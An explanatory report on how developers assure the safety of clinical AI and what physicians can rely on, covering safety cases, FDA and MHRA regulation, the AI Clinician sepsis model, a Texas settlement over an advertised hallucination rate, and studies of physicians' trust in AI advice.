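# Developers' safety assurances for clinical AI and what physicians can rely on before use

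## What a safety assurance is and why physicians need one

Clinical AI is software built with machine learning that informs or makes decisions about patient care. Different systems read scans, flag patients who may be deteriorating, or recommend drugs and doses. Newer products run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices, more than three quarters of them for radiology (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). A developer makes the system, and a deployer (a hospital, clinic or health service) puts it into use. The physician who uses it has usually had no part in either step.

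Suppose a system in an intensive care unit recommends a higher dose of a drug than the physician would have chosen. She can examine the patient, reread the chart and ask a colleague, but she cannot follow the calculation that produced the number, and often the people who designed the system cannot either. She also cannot reject every recommendation that differs from her own judgment, because a system that only repeated what she already thought would be of little use. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation study, calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The advice leads to better outcomes on average but is sometimes wrong for a particular patient, and it comes without the context that would help her recognize when.

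*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes how a physician can face a malpractice claim when a patient is harmed, whether she overrode the AI system or followed it. The patient may argue that the recommendation was the standard of care if she overrode it, or that she should have known better if she followed it. Since she cannot inspect the system, her confidence in it has to come from people who have seen more of it than she has.

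### Claim, assurance and safety case

A *safety assurance* gives grounds for confidence that a system's risk to patients is acceptably low. People often confuse it with a *safety claim*, which is an unsupported promise, such as a brochure's statement that a product is safe. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020), an article on accountability and safety from the University of York and Bradford's teaching hospitals, is the source of the phrase "grounds for confidence". The article's standard is a risk "as low as reasonably possible", which still allows for some harm.

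Developers usually deliver an assurance as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The Health Foundation, a British charity that reviewed the practice in 2012, describes it as accepted best practice in the country's safety-critical industries. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, divide a safety case into its argument and its evidence, which can include hazard analyses, design specifications, testing and trials in use. A hazard is a situation that could harm a patient, such as a model recommending an overdose. A developer who reports only that the model is 90% accurate gives evidence without an argument, and the reader can't tell whether the other 10% includes overdoses. In a safety case, the developer would name the overdose as a hazard, explain what prevents it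 and cite tests showing that the prevention works.

A developer defines a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use, users, patients and setting it is meant for, and the safety case covers only that purpose. An argument that dosing advice is safe for adults in intensive care, with specialists at hand, does not justify using the same software on a general ward at night. Habli and colleagues also quote the Health Foundation's observation that writing the argument down exposes assumptions and judgments about acceptable risk that would otherwise stay implicit, so that other people can question them.

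### From the developer to the bedside

An assurance normally passes from the developer to a regulator, then to the deployer, and finally to the physician, and each has a different view of the system.

The developer sees more of the software than anyone else does, including the training data, the design, the versions that failed and the full test results, but it sees much less of the hospitals where the software is used. Drabiak cites a survey of 29 chief medical officers about malfunctions in clinical decision support software, a category that includes much simpler tools than today's AI. Only two reported no malfunctions at their institutions. The researchers also found that software developers were mostly unaware of these problems and surprised by how often they occurred.

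A regulator sees what the developer submits. In the United States most AI devices reach the market through clearance, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA also holds information that it does not publish, and Abulibdeh and colleagues are careful to say that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor oversight. Still, little of what the regulator knows travels further. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 AI devices and counted what was missing:

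| Missing from the public summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Demographics of the patients studied | 95.5% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |

These figures measure only what was publicly reported. Some of the missing tests may well exist in a confidential file, but a hospital can't use them to decide whether to buy the device.

What the deployer can see depends on the country. England has unusually explicit rules in two National Health Service (NHS) standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the manufacturer first works through what could go wrong and keeps a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its possible effect on patients, the controls against it and the remaining risk. The manufacturer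 then presents this analysis as a clinical safety case. The hospital or practice separately assesses how it will configure and use the product. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician trained in risk management, to lead the process.

The manufacturer must give the deployer its safety case report. But AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, a guide for NHS organisations, notes that the files a manufacturer keeps under ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, remain its property. The manufacturer has to disclose only the residual risks, in the labelling, manual or instructions for use. The guide adds that the NHS standards do not apply to stand-alone medical software that is not part of a health IT system, so for some AI products the residual risks may be all that a hospital can insist on seeing. The current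 versions of both NHS standards date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* concedes that they do not adequately address the risks of newer technologies, including AI.

The physician is last in the chain, and she sees the output, the instructions for use and whatever her hospital chooses to pass on. Although she knows the patient best, she knows less about the system than anyone else involved. If an earlier party overlooked a hazard, or found one but recorded it only in a file the manufacturer kept, she has no obvious way of finding out until it appears on her ward.

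### What developers can promise, and whether physicians rely on it

The chain works best if the developer can settle whether the product is safe before anyone uses it, but Habli and colleagues argue that the developer cannot. Their central recommendation on safety is that assurance should be dynamic rather than static, because developers cannot settle every safety question while they are still designing the system.

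Their reasoning starts with the specification, the concrete description of a task from which engineers build a system. A pacemaker's task is narrow enough to write down, but treating sepsis well is not, because best practice varies between doctors and changes over time, and neither the developers nor the clinicians fully understand everything they want the system to do. The specification therefore leaves out some of what they intend, so a system can meet it perfectly and still do something no clinician wanted. Staff also change their habits once the system is on the ward, so assumptions that held when the developer wrote the safety case may stop holding.

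This puts the safety engineer in a position rather like the physician's. Philosophers commonly hold people morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing. Habli and colleagues point out that the physician makes the final decision but neither controls how the system reaches its recommendation nor fully understands it. They add that she must either work out every answer herself, in which case the system saves her little, or accept its recommendations blindly. A safety assurance is supposed to solve this problem, but a milder form of it affects the engineer who gives the assurance, who also struggles to assess and reduce the real risk to patients.

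This argument is conceptual and relies on a single example. Its point about adaptation is strongest for systems that keep learning after release, and Drabiak notes that as of 2019 the FDA had authorised only "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the developer changes them. The point about specifications applies to locked models too, because they can also be used on patients their designers never considered.

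Drabiak takes up the argument from a legal perspective and names three limits on what developers' testing can show: it may leave out the clinical context, it may use only limited data points, and it cannot fully show the system's intended function before a hospital uses the system. In the 2020 article, "limited set of data points" refers to the kinds of information a system receives about each patient, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Drabiak's shorter wording could equally mean too few patients, a separate weakness that she also discusses.

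Drabiak also credits Habli and colleagues with the claim that physicians will rely on developers' promises that an AI system is safe. The 2020 article says something slightly different. It says that assurance becomes more important to clinicians and patients when they cannot control or understand a system, and that assurance provides grounds for confidence. It reports no survey, experiment or other measurement of how physicians respond to an assurance. Physicians can have grounds for confidence without being confident. They may distrust a product that has an excellent safety case, or rely heavily on one after reading only its brochure. Drabiak's version also conflates a promise with an assurance, although a promise on its own provides no grounds for confidence.

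Whether physicians rely on developers' assurances is therefore an empirical question. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases with help from an imperfect AI system. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of their decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation. Many improved on weak advice by adjusting it. The experiment varied the format of the advice, not what physicians heard about the system's safety, so it does not test Drabiak's prediction. It does suggest that "rely" is too simple a description of how physicians use an AI system's output.

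### The AI Clinician

The 2020 article's only example is the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. They have long aimed for a standard target pressure, but a single target now seems wrong for many patients, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors. This makes sepsis an attractive problem for AI, but it also makes the system's safety hard to assure, because there is no agreed correct dose to compare its recommendations with.

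*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's design. The system takes 48 features from the patient's electronic record, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments already given, and summarises them in four-hour windows. It then assigns the patient to one of 750 "states", each a cluster of similar patients. For the next window, it recommends one of five dose bands for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible combinations. The lowest band for each is a dose of zero.

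The system learned to choose among combinations of doses by reinforcement learning, a method that finds the actions leading to the greatest reward over time. The reward was +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. From past records, the researchers estimated how often each combination of doses moved patients from one state to another. They then computed Q(s, a), the expected reward from giving doses a to a patient in state s and making the best available choices afterwards. The system recommends whichever a has the highest Q. It uses only the patient's current state, not how the patient got there, and Habli and colleagues warn that this could lead it to suggest abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. It also lacks some information that a doctor can see at the bedside, such as whether the patient is visibly waterlogged.

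The researchers developed the model using records of 17,083 past intensive care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of the admissions to build 500 candidate models and the rest to choose the best one. They then tested that model on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the AI's choices at 84.5 and of the doctors' actual choices at 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. No patient in either dataset was treated on the system's advice, so the results are estimates of what might have happened if doctors had followed it.

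As a precaution, the researchers let the system choose only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237, the system recommends an action that at most 5% of doctors chose. That might be a better treatment that most doctors miss or an error, and the records alone are not enough to tell which.

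Imperial's public account of the work was bolder. Its press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (Wighton), reported that the system matched or beat the human doctors' decisions 98% of the time and had learned from about 100,000 patients, though that total includes many whose records were used only to test it. The release did mention plans for hospital trials. In their reply the following year, the researchers described the same system as a proof of concept, evaluated only on past data and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". A doctor who read only the press release would have seen an impressive claim but had very little information with which to judge it.

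## What developers claim and what regulatory clearance adds

Imperial was publicising a research project, but companies make similar claims to the hospitals that buy their software and the physicians who use it. Five kinds of claim are common, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What a hospital would need to see |
|---|---|
| An accuracy figure | Results on patients from outside the development data, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately |
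| An error or hallucination rate | What counts as an error, what the developer counted, and who did the checking |
| "Cleared by the regulator" | The intended purpose that the regulator cleared and the tests the developer submitted |
| "A clinician stays in control" | How often clinicians notice and correct the system's mistakes |
| A published study | Whether it used old records or live patients, and which version of the software |

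An accuracy figure can be very misleading when a condition is rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients on a ward develop sepsis. Software that never raises an alert is useless, but it is 95% accurate because it is right about the other 950. A second system detects 40 of the 50 cases but also raises 150 false alarms. It is right about 840 patients, so its accuracy is only 84%, although only this system could help anybody. A physician would learn more from its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it detects (40 out of 50, or 80%), and its *positive predictive value*, the share of its alerts that are correct (40 out of 190, or 21%).

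The positive predictive value also depends on where the hospital uses the system. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same software would produce about 8 correct alerts and 156 false ones, so roughly one alert in 20 would be right. A hospital therefore needs to know which patients' records the developer used for the test and how common the condition was among those patients. It also needs results from *external validation*, which means testing the finished model on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it.

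A published study gives a hospital more to check than a brochure does, but researchers publish very different kinds of test. The AI Clinician's published results came entirely from old records. Some studies test the software alone and others test it with its users. The two kinds of test can produce very different figures, as they did in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, so one figure is a poor guide to the other.

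The claim that a clinician stays in control describes the users rather than the software. It is usually true in the sense that a clinician signs the order, but it is evidence of safety only if there is a record of what clinicians do with the output. WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve payment for treatments in advance, produced such a record, which is public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a commentary blog, reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests and that the approved share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These figures give some measure of what human review changed, but the pilot concerns payment rather than treatment, and they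 do not show whether reviewers also caught requests that the AI had wrongly approved.

### An advertised error rate: Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Like other products built on language models, it can hallucinate, or produce incorrect or misleading output. Hospitals considering the software will want to know how often this happens, and Pieces claimed that it was rare.

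On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. According to his press release, at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time so that its software could summarise the data for staff. Pieces had advertised its products as "highly accurate", with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. After an investigation, the state alleged that such figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety.

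Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000, the same figure it gave for "severe" hallucinations. A hospital would have needed the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know how the two claims differed.

The unit matters just as much. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had recently announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. If the rate applies to whole summaries, fewer than one in 100,000 means fewer than 54 severe hallucinations in 5.4 million summaries. If it applies to individual statements, and a summary contains 20, the same rate would allow more than 1,000. A hospital would also want to know who looked for the errors and whether they compared each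 summary with the full record, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can spot a contradiction but can't tell that a diagnosis was invented or an allergy left out. A rate that low is also hard to demonstrate, because supporting it with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 checked outputs without a single severe error.

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, an agreement in which a company promises to follow certain practices, and it dealt mainly with definitions. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, a law firm's summary, says that all of Pieces' advertising must clearly and conspicuously define the metrics it uses. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces may instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics. The state also announced that the company had agreed to disclose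 correctly how accurate its products are.

In a statement to HIPAA Journal, Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate correctly. The company said the agreement concerned only that rate and was not a financial settlement, and that the state's press release misrepresented what it had signed. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can rescind it after one year if Pieces asks.

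No court decided who was right, so the case doesn't establish the software's error rate. It does show that the hospitals could do little with the number they had. Without a definition and a method, an exact-looking rate is the same kind of safety claim as "highly accurate", even though it appears more rigorous. The state acted under consumer protection law, which applies to advertising for any product, including software like this that medical device regulators may never have reviewed.

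### What clearance attests

FDA review gives physicians more assurance than a developer's word alone, but how much more depends on the route the product took to market. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It demands the most from developers of Class III devices, the highest-risk group, who must supply clinical evidence before the agency approves a device for sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) process. Developers of new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can instead use de novo classification.

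In a 510(k) submission, the developer compares its device with one already on sale, covering intended use, technology and the results of performance testing. For example, a developer might have a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's list. It would find an earlier program with the same purpose, describe how the two differ, and submit tests showing that the new one detects bleeding about as well. It might run those tests on stored scans whose correct readings are known. If the FDA agrees the two programs are equivalent, it clears the new one.

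Clearance of this kind is valuable because someone outside the company has examined the intended purpose and the test results, and the developer takes on continuing duties, including reporting adverse events and keeping a quality management system. But the FDA's decision rests on a comparison with an earlier program. If nobody knows whether the earlier program helped patients, equivalence to it cannot show whether the new one will. The earlier program may also have been cleared by comparison with an older one. Clearance covers only the stated purpose, so clearance for reordering a radiologist's list is not evidence that the software can safely rule out a bleed when no radiologist is available.

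Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. The public summaries leave out so much that outside readers often cannot tell what testing the rest had. The lack of an outcome study matters more for software that recommends treatment than for software that measures the size of a heart chamber, where agreement with expert measurements may be enough. For treatment software, the main question is whether patients fare better, and accurate predictions alone do not show this.

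The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had grown to about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first entry dates from 1995.

The FDA designed its system for products that change little after review, but developers may want to update AI software often. A substantial change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let developers include a *predetermined change control plan* in their application that lists the changes they intend to make and how they will assess each one. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. A physician may therefore be using a version that the FDA never examined individually, although it did examine the procedure for producing it.

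The Congressional Research Service found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised for sale as of June 2026, so developers of these products cannot yet claim clearance. Generative AI produces new text or images, and includes the language models that write summaries and answer physicians' questions. In March 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients. This designation speeds up the FDA's work with a developer on a promising device. It does not permit the developer to sell the device, and "FDA breakthrough" in an advertisement does not mean that the FDA has found the product safe.

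People disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it would need to oversee AI devices as it thinks best. Others think existing law is flexible enough, partly because it lets the agency exempt whole types of Class II device from advance review. The FDA has considered exempting several kinds of radiology AI. If it did, physicians would not have even a comparison with an earlier device to rely on for those products.

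### Products that no regulator reviews

The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from that definition, among them programs for hospital administration, electronic patient records and tools that only store, transfer or display certain data. It also removed some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician decide what to do. To qualify, a product has to meet four conditions:

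1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with general medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

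Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first condition, which keeps AI that reads scans under FDA review. Products that advise patients directly fail the third. For software that recommends a diagnosis or a dose to a physician, the fourth condition matters most. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes it in full. The condition turns the claim that a clinician stays in control into a legal test. If the physician can check the reasoning herself, the law treats her as the safeguard and the FDA does not review the product before it is used.

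It is hard to say what reviewing the basis of a machine-learned recommendation would mean. The developer of a system like the AI Clinician could show a physician the 48 features the system used, the cluster it assigned her patient to, and the expected reward for each of the 25 dose combinations. She could confirm that the blood pressure was right, but she could not easily tell whether the other patients in the cluster resembled hers in the ways that matter, or whether the reward estimates were sound. A published guideline is much easier to check, because she can read the recommendation and the trials behind it.

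The FDA's interpretation of the four conditions therefore greatly affects how many products it sees. On 6 January 2026, the agency replaced its 2022 interpretation with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote into the law, and that these discouraged companies from developing useful tools. The argument has some force, because an agency should not extend its authority beyond the law, and a requirement that keeps a good sepsis alert off the market can harm patients too. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

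Lawyers disagreed about how much the guidance had changed. Cooley describes the updates as incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor, so they find it unusual that the FDA issued them without asking for public comment. They also note that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, despite the commissioner's emphasis on it.

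A more basic objection applies to both the 2016 law and the guidance. If Habli and colleagues are right that a physician does not fully understand how an AI system reaches its recommendations, many of these systems should fail the fourth condition and remain under FDA review. In practice, the developer first judges whether its own product is a device, which the Congressional Research Service notes can be difficult to determine. A developer that decides its product's recommendations are easy enough to review has no reason to apply for clearance. A physician who encounters the product at work may have no way of knowing that the developer made this decision, or on what grounds.

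On 7 January, the day after it issued the new guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 guidance document, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*, which divided the evaluation of medical software into three parts. For a sepsis alert, the developer would first show that what the alert measures is associated with sepsis, then that the program calculates its output correctly, and finally that the output identifies sepsis in the patients for whom the product is meant. The document was not binding, so withdrawing it did not remove a legal duty to test, but developers and hospitals lost a shared description of adequate clinical testing. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the week's changes together as a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health.

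In Britain, manufacturers can declare for themselves that a product belongs in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) without an outside assessment. A National Commission into the Regulation of AI found that many AI products have reached the market this way. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission concluded the practice has left a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients, and that some of these products may warrant more oversight before use. The commission wants a new classification system, among other reforms. In earlier research that the MHRA published for the commission, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought its requirements for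 clinical evidence were insufficient.

Some ambient voice tools, which listen to a consultation and write it up, fall outside British device regulation. The MHRA has confirmed this for some tools whose sole purpose is to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The reasoning is similar to that behind the American exemption, since a clinician is supposed to read the draft before anyone acts on it. But a summary can still affect treatment. If the tool leaves out a penicillin allergy and a doctor signs the note without noticing, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. The MHRA advises users to consider what information and practices they need to deploy these products safely, which leaves much of the work to the hospital. In England, NHS standards can still require a safety case if the tool is part of a health IT system.

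### The US disclosure rule and its removal

For a time, American hospitals could get some of that information about predictive tools whether or not the FDA had reviewed them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and its HTI-1 regulation made disclosure a condition of certification for software that offered a predictive tool. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the regulation's definition of a predictive tool covers technology that learns relationships from training or example data and uses them to support decisions. This would include a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score.

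From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These covered much of what the brochure's accuracy figure leaves out:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data from which it learned
- how the developer had validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

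People in the field call such a disclosure a *model card* and often compare it to a nutrition label. The regulation also required developers to carry out risk management for these tools. A model card gave the hospital information to form its own judgment of a tool. It was not a form of clearance, because ONC did not check whether the tool was safe enough to use.

ONC has now abolished both requirements. In December 2025 it proposed a deregulatory package called HTI-5. Its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, listed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision, and one of the revisions was to eliminate the model card. The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria and revised seven, but it still eliminated the model card. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health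 IT Compliance*, reports that the other 39 were left intact. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the procedure the department followed, gives 28 December 2026 as the date when most of the rule takes effect. The disclosure requirement remains in force until then.

ONC's main argument was that the model cards did not serve their purpose. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency found that clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC had already cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage, along with the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC adds that developers will have more time for what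 hospitals need and that easier certification will bring more competitors into the market. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, puts the expected savings at about $1.5 billion for the whole package, not just the model cards.

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed ending the requirement. Some accepted that physicians seldom read the cards but thought this mattered little, because the main readers were the hospital committees that choose software, negotiate contracts and oversee safety. That seems to be how hospitals buy software. A physician on a night shift has no time to study training data, but she benefits if a colleague has already done so and refused a tool never tested on patients like hers. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that the cards were useless. A count of how often hospitals rejected or restricted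 a tool after reading its card would be better evidence.

ONC's other reason was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. This is reasonable for the tools that the FDA reviews. But many of the tools inside health records fall outside its review, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so only the nondiscrimination rule applies to them. For example, a readmission score may use no images, and its developer may judge that a clinician can review it for herself. The FDA does not examine such a score because the clinician can supposedly check it. After 28 December, no federal certification rule will require the developer to give her hospital the information that would help her check it.

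Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write them into purchase contracts and request them again with every model update. It also advises hospitals to monitor the tool's performance themselves, because certification will no longer require the developer to manage its risks. A large hospital group may well have the bargaining power and staff to do this, but a small clinic that buys a standard product on standard terms may not. Its physicians would then have little to rely on besides the developer's own claims.

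## How assurances change physicians' trust

A fairly simple experiment could test Drabiak's claim that physicians will rely on developers' promises of safety. Researchers would show two groups of physicians the same cases and AI advice. They would tell one group that the system was 95% accurate or had FDA clearance, tell the other group nothing, and count how often each group followed the advice. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, because following good advice doesn't show misplaced trust. The researchers would also have to record what physicians did, not just what they said about the system, because *trust*, an attitude towards a system, often doesn't match *reliance*, which is what a physician does with its advice.

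Few studies of physicians have used a design close to this one. Most have varied something related, such as the apparent source of the advice, how much physicians read about the tool, or the evidence shown beside an answer.

### Labels and descriptions

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment in which 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

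The radiologists rated the advice roughly half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. Wrong advice misled many participants regardless of its supposed source. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. Radiologists followed advice they attributed to AI about as readily as advice they attributed to a colleague, so a survey of attitudes alone would have overstated how wary they were in practice.

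The researchers also assured every participant that the source, human or AI, had a performance record "on par with experts in the field". This assurance may have made participants more willing to accept bad advice, but there is no way to tell without a comparison group that did not read it.

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) varied what physicians read about a tool and is the closest test so far of Drabiak's claim. The study surveyed 420 American family and internal medicine physicians about an imaginary system called MedAssist, which advised on whether to prescribe an antidepressant to a patient or, in another version, whether to refer her for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some physicians read a five-sentence description of how the hospital used the tool and which records it drew on. Others read ten sentences, which added where the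 developers had built and trained the system, what data they had used, and its AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who do not. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The longer description did not change physicians' stated trust in the tool or their willingness to use it. It also had no significant effect on whether they thought the tool had improved the patient's care, or on their confidence in their decisions. Physicians who read the longer description were more confident by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

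Physicians' backgrounds mattered more. Those who had used AI before, or knew it well enough to partly explain how it works, agreed more strongly that MedAssist had improved their confidence (0.27 points higher) and the patient's care (0.35 points higher), but they did not rate the tool as more trustworthy. Prior experience was not randomly assigned, so enthusiasm for AI could explain both the experience and the higher ratings.

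Five more sentences of information, including an accuracy figure, changed very little, which is some evidence against the simplest version of Drabiak's claim. But both groups learned that the hospital already used the tool, which may have been enough assurance. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare a good AUC with a poor one, so the experiment tested the effect of the amount of information, not of how favourable it was. The physicians reported what they would think and do about an invented patient. They answered between May 2023 and January 2024, when only 19% of them had used AI in clinical practice.

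### Disclosures that changed ratings more than choices

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared favourable with unfavourable information. Of the 284 physicians invited, 32 took part: 16 internal medicine residents, 13 fellows training in blood and cancer medicine, and three fully qualified specialists. Each worked through 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The patient was always a 62-year-old man, but his general fitness, his kidney and lung disease, and the genetic risk of his cancer varied. In each case, the physician chose between two unnamed treatments, labelled red and blue.

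The information arrived in tiers:

1. The results of a simulated randomised trial, which always showed better survival with red, and a notice of whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. A simulated machine learning model's predictions of survival and side effects for this particular patient.
3. A disclosure about the model, covering whether its training data included patients like this one and how well it had performed on patients from other institutions.

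At every tier, the physicians chose a treatment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. From the second tier on, they also rated the model's reliability.

When the model's predictions matched the trial's results, almost no physicians changed treatment after seeing them. When the predictions contradicted the trial on survival, most physicians usually switched away from the red treatment. In one case where both the trial and the training data suited the patient, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 21 of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to blue. In a similar case where the model also predicted more side effects from red, 28 (88%) switched. The physicians switched at the second tier, before reading the disclosure for that patient. Hussain and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with automation bias, the tendency to follow advice because it comes from a machine.

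Switching may also have been reasonable, since the researchers invented the data and there was no correct treatment. Some of the patients were too unwell to have entered the trial, and a personal prediction might well be the better guide for them. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which the researchers acknowledge encouraged this view. Each physician also saw all 12 cases in turn. By the second case she had already read a disclosure with the model's performance figures, so the first case was the only one in which she followed the model without knowing anything about its validation.

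The effect of the disclosure is clearest in two cases that were identical except that one of the men also had chronic kidney disease. The model's training data included patients like the man without kidney disease but none like the man with it. In both cases, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, which contradicted the trial.

| | Training data included similar patients | Training data included no similar patients |
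|---|---|---|
| Chose blue after the trial results | 7 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Chose blue after the model's predictions | 25 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Chose blue after the disclosure | 27 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Mean reliability rating before the disclosure | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Mean reliability rating after the disclosure | 6.5 | 4.8 |

The physicians noticed the disclosure and their ratings moved in the right direction, but hardly any of them changed treatment. Reliability ratings rose in all eight cases with a favourable disclosure and fell in all four with an unfavourable one. Hussain and colleagues report the size of these changes as Cohen's *d*, which compares the average change with how much it varied from person to person. By convention, 0.8 is large. The rises ranged from 0.15, in a case where the ratings were already high, to 1.12, and the falls from 0.43 to 0.94. Having a second look at a case would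 not explain why the ratings moved in opposite directions.

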